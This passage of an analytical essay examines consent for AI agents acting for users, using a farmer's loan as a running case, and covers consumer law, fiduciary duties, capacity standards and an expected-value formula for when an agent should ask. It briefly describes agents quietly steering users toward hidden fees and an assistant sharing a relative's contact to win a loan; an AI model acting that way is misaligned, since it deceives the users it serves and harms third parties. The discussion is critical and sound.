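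A cooling-off period can end before the borrower notices anything wrong. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw, for example, would expire well before the farmer's first debit. A pause before the assistant sends her data would protect her better. She would also need a reminder while she could still cancel.

Logs help people find out afterwards what went wrong. According to ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, most systems can prove who had permission to instruct an agent, but not why the agent acted as it did. Engineers ITPro interviewed want each action to be linked to the original request. For the farmer, the log should include a recording of the explanation she heard, like India's recorded consent discussions. The company shouldn't hold the only copy, because it might have to pay for any problems people find in the log.

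Under the CIOMS guidelines, people injured by a research procedure should get free treatment and compensation for lost wages without having to prove negligence, and researchers may not ask them to give up this right. Practice often falls short of this standard. US federal rules, for example, require researchers to tell participants in riskier studies whether compensation is available, but do not require them to provide it.

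Under an equivalent for agents, the farmer would get a refund whenever the log showed that the assistant had broken her instructions or described the loan wrongly. She would not have to work out whether the developer, the phone company or a plug-in was at fault. EU payment law already makes banks refund most payments that a customer did not authorise, but it is unclear whether this covers payments an assistant makes against the customer's instructions. A refund also can't retrieve the farmer's contacts, so the data limit is still needed.

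Brown and Yamoah want diagnostic agents to have a human contact. A similar contact for the farmer would have to speak her language, answer an ordinary phone call and have the power to halt an application. A call centre that can only read the terms back to her would not be enough.

### Legal duties that a click does not remove

In March 2026, the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which applies existing law to businesses that use agents with customers. A business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026), so the phone company couldn't blame the developer for a misleading description of the loan. The CMA asks businesses to test their agents, monitor them and fix problems promptly, though its guidance is not binding (RPC, *CMA guidance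 on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*). Breaking the underlying law can cost a business up to 10 percent of its annual global turnover (Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026).

EU law already contains several duties that apply even if the user has agreed to everything:

- Companies may not mislead or pressure consumers, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.
- They may collect only the personal data they need, under the GDPR. Consent to share a contact list does not make the list necessary.
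- They may not use AI to exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban in the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025.
- Lenders must check whether a consumer is likely to repay, and may lend only if the answer is yes. If they check by automated means, the borrower can ask for a person to review the decision. These rules come from a revised Consumer Credit Directive and were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

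The rule on lending would help the farmer most, because a lender would have to consider whether she could pay a month after planting. But consumer law generally protects people acting outside their trade, and she is borrowing to grow a crop for sale, so several of these protections might not cover her loan even if she lived in the EU.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed further EU rules in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The act would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers and allow fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law entered into force. The proposal also covers AI agents that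 act for consumers, but *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect people well in that area.

Part of the proposal would still leave users to protect themselves. For addictive features such as endless scrolling, companies would mainly have to provide an off switch, which hardly protects someone who can't read the settings menu. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt businesses. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with more confusing settings and more frustrated users.

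New privacy rules in California require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, including lending, to tell people beforehand, offer a way to opt out and explain on request what the system did. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027.

The farmer may live somewhere with none of this. Brown and Yamoah cite a 2024 count in which seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation. General laws on lending, fraud and data may still protect her, as Kenya's lending rules show, but someone has to enforce them.

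### A duty of loyalty

Some relationships carry stricter duties than an ordinary sale does. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance must act for the child's benefit (loyalty) and with reasonable skill (care). He may not lend the money to his own business, even at a fair rate. Doctors owe patients similar duties, because patients depend on them and can't easily check their work.

Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* proposes that AI agents should have a strong "duty of loyalty" to the people who use them, because agents under corporate control might quietly steer people towards hidden fees, bad contracts or products with higher profit margins. If the phone company owed such a duty, it could not let its commission decide which lender the assistant recommends. A duty of care would make the company responsible for reading the terms properly. The company would owe both duties, since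 the assistant can't own anything or pay damages.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and cannot serve both shareholders and users faithfully if the business makes money by acting against its users. A doctor, by contrast, may be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but her livelihood doesn't normally depend on making patients worse off.

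A legal duty to users would probably limit what directors could do for shareholders, because directors must obey the law. But a court would have to find that the assistant had favoured one lender, and a slight bias across thousands of recommendations is hard to prove. It would be safer to remove the commission, or to pay the company the same amount whichever lender the user chooses and even if she borrows nothing.

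A duty of loyalty also has a loophole, because clients can usually agree to a fiduciary's conflict of interest if they understand it. The company could add a clause about commissions and ask the farmer to say yes, which would make her protection depend on understanding again. For users like her, the law would have to forbid some conflicts outright. It would also need to protect her cousin separately, since an assistant loyal only to the farmer might hand over his number to get her a better loan.

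### Limits that bind people who do understand

A schoolteacher who fully understands the loan may still resent a two-day wait or a cap on what she can borrow. Research ethics committees face the same complaint because they sometimes keep informed adults out of trials they want to join. In *Facing Up to Paternalism in Research Ethics* (2007), Miller and Wertheimer accept that such review is paternalistic. They defend much of it by arguing that many people can't judge the risks for themselves and that assessing everyone individually is impractical.

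In 2003, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a way to compare the benefits and costs of a limit. Let *p* be the share of people who would make a mistake, *B* the limit's average benefit to each of them, and *C* its average cost to each of the others. Ignoring the cost of running it, the limit does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose 30 percent of borrowers misunderstand the debits, and a two-day wait saves each of them ten days' income on average but costs each of the others half a day's. Averaged over all borrowers, the benefit is 3 days' income and the cost is 0.35. A ban that saved the same amount but cost each informed borrower ten days' income would do more harm than good, because the average benefit would still be 3 days' income but the average cost would be 7.

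This calculation doesn't fully answer the schoolteacher's objection. She loses half a day's income for the sake of strangers, and their gain doesn't compensate her. The company should therefore let people change any limit that protects only themselves. The change must require more than another tap on "yes", or people who misunderstand the loan will remove the limit too. The schoolteacher and the farmer could each skip the wait by explaining when the debits start and where the money will come from.

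Other limits should stay however well the borrower understands the loan. A ban on calling her relatives protects people who never agreed to it. Logs, independent testing and compensation don't override anyone's choice, though they may raise the price of a loan a little. A ban on charging debts without warning or hiding fees restricts the lender, and informed borrowers have little reason to want either practice.

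Strict limits could also drive lenders away and leave the farmer with a village moneylender who offers no cooling-off period. So a monitoring board should also count the people who could not get a loan and ask them what they did instead.

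## Comprehension checks and surrogate decisions compared on one case

Spending limits and cooling-off periods reduce the damage a bad loan can do, but someone still has to accept or refuse the farmer's loan before the rains. She could decide for herself after passing a comprehension check, or her brother, a farm adviser or the assistant could act as her surrogate.

| | Comprehension check | Surrogate decision |
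|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A user who can answer, and facts that someone can explain in her language | Someone who knows her and also understands the loan |
| Who controls the result | The farmer, once she passes a test that someone else wrote | The surrogate |
| How errors come to light | A wrong answer reveals a misunderstanding before she signs, but only on points the test covers | Usually after the loss, if at all |
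| Cost to the user | Several minutes, and perhaps some embarrassment | Very little time, but she loses the decision |
| Openness to abuse | The company can write easy questions or coach her | The surrogate can favour himself or the lender |

The two methods differ most in how people discover errors. If her brother wrongly accepts the loan, she finds out when the first debit empties her account, and even then she can't easily tell whether he misjudged her wishes or the harvest was just late. If he wrongly refuses it, she may never learn about the offer.

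Both comprehension checks and surrogate decisions can be abused, but a dishonest check is easier to catch because an outsider can read the questions and listen to the recorded answers. An outsider has no such record for checking a surrogate's claim about what she would have wanted.

For a user who can speak for herself, the comprehension check seems better in every way except that it takes longer. Neither method helps much with the lender's unpublished score, because the brother can't evaluate it either.

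### Demanding more when more is at stake

A thorough check makes sense for the loan but would be absurd for a bag of seed. Medical ethics has a well-known proposal for matching the test to the stakes, called the sliding scale. It concerns decision-making capacity, which many of these writers call competence. The ethicist James Drane set out three levels in 1985, which Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, describe before criticising them:

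1. If a treatment is safe and clearly beneficial, the patient only has to be aware of her situation and agree.
2. If the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or there are real alternatives, she must understand the risks and outcomes of each option and decide on that basis.
3. If her decision is dangerous and looks irrational to doctors and the public, she must give reasons that show she has thought it through and related it to her own values. The reasons can be unpopular, but not purely private.

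On this scale, buying seed at the usual price would be at the first level, and a loan repaid after harvest would be at the second. A loan whose debits begin when she has nothing to sell is close to the third.

In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1986) defend much the same idea, which they developed further in a 1989 book. The worse the expected harms and benefits of a patient's choice look compared with those of the alternatives, the more competence they require of her. They aim to balance her freedom against her welfare.

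*The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1997) summarises a problem that the bioethicist Mark Wicclair raised for this view. If accepting a treatment is much safer than refusing it, a patient could count as competent to accept it but not to refuse it. This is odd, because she needs to understand the same facts either way. It also makes the choice look like a sham, since she is free to decide only if she agrees with her doctor.

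Culver and Gert support this point with the example of a patient whom two doctors examine. The doctors agree on everything he says and understands, but only one thinks his condition is dangerous. On Drane's scale, one doctor would judge him competent to refuse further tests and the other would judge him incompetent, even though they disagree only about his illness. Culver and Gert would rather admit openly that doctors may sometimes overrule a competent patient, if he has no adequate reason for refusing and the refusal would bring death or serious permanent injury. Buchanan and Brock reply that doctors would abuse such a rule against people with unusual values.

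Defenders of the scale can accept that ability doesn't change with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the patient to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school, but someone might reasonably demand a lower chance of failure when the place is at stake. The encyclopedia notes that this demand seems to be about protection more than ability.

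I think it is better to keep the standard fixed and ask for better evidence that the person meets it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, argues that raising the threshold catches more people who lack capacity only by wrongly failing more people who have it. Better evidence can reduce both mistakes. Pugh's example is Elliot, who breaks his leg and refuses to go back to his care home. Staff worry that he is confused and depressed. They could consult a specialist in old-age psychiatry and ask his daughter whether his wishes fit what he has said before, and either source might strengthen or weaken the case that he has capacity. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also treats risk as a matter of evidence, partly to avoid Wicclair's problem.

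Pugh rejects the objection that a less careful test is just a lower standard, like an easy exam. Pugh replies that students can pass an easy exam without having learnt the material, but this doesn't change what it means to have learnt it. More careful tests also take longer, and having their judgement questioned can distress people or make them doubt it. Pugh therefore reserves the most thorough tests for the riskiest decisions.

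*Patients' Decision-Making Competence* (Schöne-Seifert, 2017) also rejects the sliding scale, but distinguishes two versions of it. In the first, the threshold for competence depends on which option the patient picks, which leads to Wicclair's problem. The second is at least coherent. Its threshold depends on the whole set of options, so a patient might be competent to accept or refuse nose drops, but not to accept or refuse treatment for severe neurological damage.

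This suggests that the assistant should choose its questions before it knows what the farmer will decide. One closed question is enough for the seed, while the loan needs the full check. She can still refuse without answering anything, because nobody has a right to lend her money or take her data unless she agrees, not because she is more capable of refusing than of accepting.

### A formula for when to ask

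The sliding scale doesn't show when a question is worth asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tries to work this out for a robot that can either carry out the repair it thinks is right or ask a person first. In the paper's worked example, if the robot diagnoses 40 percent of failures correctly, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80 percent, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

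A similar calculation can compare ways of deciding for the farmer. The expected value of a method is:

V = (1 − *q*)*ab* − *quh* − *c*

- *q* is the chance that she would reject the action if she were fully informed.
- *a* is the share of wanted actions that the method lets through.
- *u* is the share of unwanted actions that it lets through.
- *b* is the benefit of a wanted action, including any loss it spares her, such as an unplanted season.
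- *h* is the harm of an unwanted action.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

The first term is what she gains when the method lets through something she wants, and the second is what she loses when it lets through something she doesn't. Refusing everything scores 0. The table assumes that *q* is 0.1 and that asking is free, and gives each value as a multiple of *b*:

| Method | *a* | *u* | *h* = *b* | *h* = 10*b* | *h* = 100*b* |
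|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1 | 1 | **0.80** | −0.10 | −9.10 |
| Conventional prompt | 0.917 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.28 | −4.67 |
| Consequence summary | 0.858 | 0.242 | 0.75 | **0.53** | −1.65 |
| Surrogate | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −2.59 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The prompt rates come from Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, and the surrogate's rate comes from the 68 percent average accuracy in Shalowitz and colleagues' review. The two studies differ greatly and neither involved loans, so the calculation illustrates the structure of the choice but does not estimate how much any method would help a real borrower. It also has no row for a comprehension check, because the approval study did not test one. The consequence summary comes closest, since it shows the user, before she answers, what will happen.

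When a mistake does no more harm than a success does good, acting without asking does best, because asking blocks more benefit than the harm it prevents. Suppose instead that the seed loan would gain a farmer 20 days' income if she wants it and cost her 200 if she doesn't, so *h* is 10*b*. Acting without asking then loses her two days' income on average, while the consequence summary gains her nearly eleven and the surrogate about six. If a mistake could cost her the farm, *h* might be 100*b*, and every method does worse than refusing.

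A method does better than refusing as long as:

*h*/*b* < (*a*/*u*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*

With *q* at 0.1, the last fraction is 9, so acting without asking stops being worthwhile when *h* reaches 9*b*. The corresponding thresholds are 15*b* for the conventional prompt, about 19*b* for the surrogate and about 32*b* for the consequence summary. As the possible harm grows, the number of good actions a method lets through matters less, and its ability to tell good actions from bad, measured by *a*/*u*, matters more.

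The surrogate's figures probably overstate his value, because they assume that he is right 68 percent of the time whether or not she would want the loan. Surrogates seem to be much worse at recognising unusual wishes. With the rates from Bryant and colleagues' randomised-trial scenario (about 89 percent right for patients who gave the usual answer and 21 percent for the rest), the surrogate's value at *h* = 10*b* drops from 0.29*b* to almost nothing.

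In daily use, prompting a tired user would also be worth almost nothing at *h* = 10*b* if she approved 97 percent of safe requests and 86 percent of dangerous ones, roughly as in Anthropic's data.

### Changing the assumptions

The ranking depends heavily on *q*. These are the values at *h* = 10*b*, again with no cost of asking:

| Chance she would reject it | Act | Conventional prompt | Consequence summary | Surrogate | Best choice |
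|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.64 | Act |
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.29 | Consequence summary |
| 30% | −2.30 | −1.01 | −0.13 | −0.48 | Refuse |

For this loan, *q* could easily be above 10 percent, since many farmers would presumably reject debits that start before they have anything to sell. But a comprehension check can change *q*. Once the farmer has shown that she understands the loan and still wants it, she is close to being the informed user in the formula. If the chance that fuller information would change her mind were only 1 in 200, sending the application would be worthwhile as long as *h* stayed below 199*b*. The negative numbers in the last column of the first table are therefore no reason to refuse someone who has understood the loan.

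People also find it hard to agree on how serious the harm is. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students independently judged 156 actions that an agent might take, such as permanently deleting a disposable cache file or a finished thesis. They agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act without further input (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If three people with similar training disagree this much, a phone company should ask farmers how bad an empty account is in planting season rather than let its engineers guess.

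The burden of asking matters most for small tasks. Users of the consequence summary took a median of 33 seconds to decide. That is trivial next to 20 days' income, but if the action would save her only a minute, *c* is about 0.55*b*, which exceeds the gain of 0.53*b*. The robot example shows a similar effect. When the penalty for a question is 1, the robot should ask unless it is right at least 82 percent of the time. When the penalty is 6, that threshold falls to 24 percent, and when it is 10, the robot should never ask.

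Time is only part of *c*. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should ask for confirmation and counts only time, though it recommends adding money, emotional burden and risk. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts separate penalties for interrupting the user, questioning her, making a mistake and using her private data. Approval fatigue also adds to *c*, but with a delay.

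An agent can sometimes find the answer itself instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many searches should fail before an agent asks a person. In its example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. So the assistant should read the contract before it interrupts the farmer in her field, though it can't find out by searching whether her son plans to send money next month.

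### The worth of deciding for oneself

A good result counts the same in the formula whoever chose it. A surrogate who is always right, so that *a* is 1 and *u* is 0, would score 0.9*b* however large the harm, and no way of asking the farmer could score higher. Under the formula, the assistant should then never consult her about anything, even though she had agreed to none of it.

Pugh explains what is missing with an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which someone smokes while knowing that it is bad for him. If we think we should respect his choice, the reason can't be that he is the best judge of his interests, because he thinks he is acting against them. Dworkin thinks the reason is that making our own choices lets us live by our own values.

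It would be better to use the formula only after settling whose decision it is. The loan is the farmer's decision, so the calculation can help the assistant choose how carefully to ask her, but it can't justify leaving her out. Adding a term to the formula for the value of making one's own decision would not be enough, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any fixed number. The assistant could then override an informed choice whenever the sums were large.

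Some people would gladly let someone else choose. Shalowitz and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether patients care more about which decision gets made or about who makes it.

The formula also leaves out her cousin, who bears part of the risk without appearing in *b* or *h*.

### Combining the two

The assistant can combine a comprehension check with a surrogate. A farm adviser could pick the most suitable lender, and the assistant could then check that the farmer understands one or two consequences before it applies for the loan. She would get expert help with the comparison and still make the decision.

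The formula suggests when the extra step is worthwhile. Suppose a loan goes ahead only if both the surrogate and the farmer approve it, she sees a consequence summary, and their mistakes are independent. The share of wanted loans that get through is 0.68 × 0.858, or 0.58, and the share of unwanted ones is 0.32 × 0.242, or 0.08. With *q* at 0.1 and asking free, the results are:

| Method | *h* = *b* | *h* = 10*b* | *h* = 30*b* | Stops beating refusal at |
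|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence summary alone | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.05 | about 32*b* |
| Surrogate, then summary | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.29 | about 68*b* |

The combination is worse for modest risks, because either person can turn down a good loan. It becomes better than the summary at about *h* = 15*b*. In practice it might lose fewer good loans, since an adviser who rejects one lender can suggest another.

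But the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If the farmer hears that an expert recommends the loan, she may stop looking for problems, much as some participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops changed their answers to match the system's. The assistant should therefore question her about the consequences before telling her what the adviser thinks.

It should also choose questions that cover what the adviser can't know. He can read a contract better than she can, but only she knows what will be in her account a month after planting. Two questions from the full check would address most of the danger: where the money for the first debit will come from, and what the lender can do if it isn't there.

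If she says that her son will pay, the adviser may change his recommendation. If she says that she will repay the loan from the harvest, he can look for a lender with later repayments while the assistant explains.

A monitor can also block clear violations and leave only uncertain cases to the user. Hossain and colleagues suggest telling her what evidence is missing. For example, if the assistant can't tell what an attachment contains, it could say, "This lender wants a file from your phone, and I can't see whether your family's numbers are in it. Shall I leave it out?"

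Another combination divides the loan decision by subject. The farmer would decide about the debits, which she can understand, and a farmers' association would judge whether the lender's scoring, which she can't understand, is acceptable. She should know that the association is doing this and be able to turn down a lender it has approved. If it has rejected a lender, the assistant should tell her why before she spends time on the terms.
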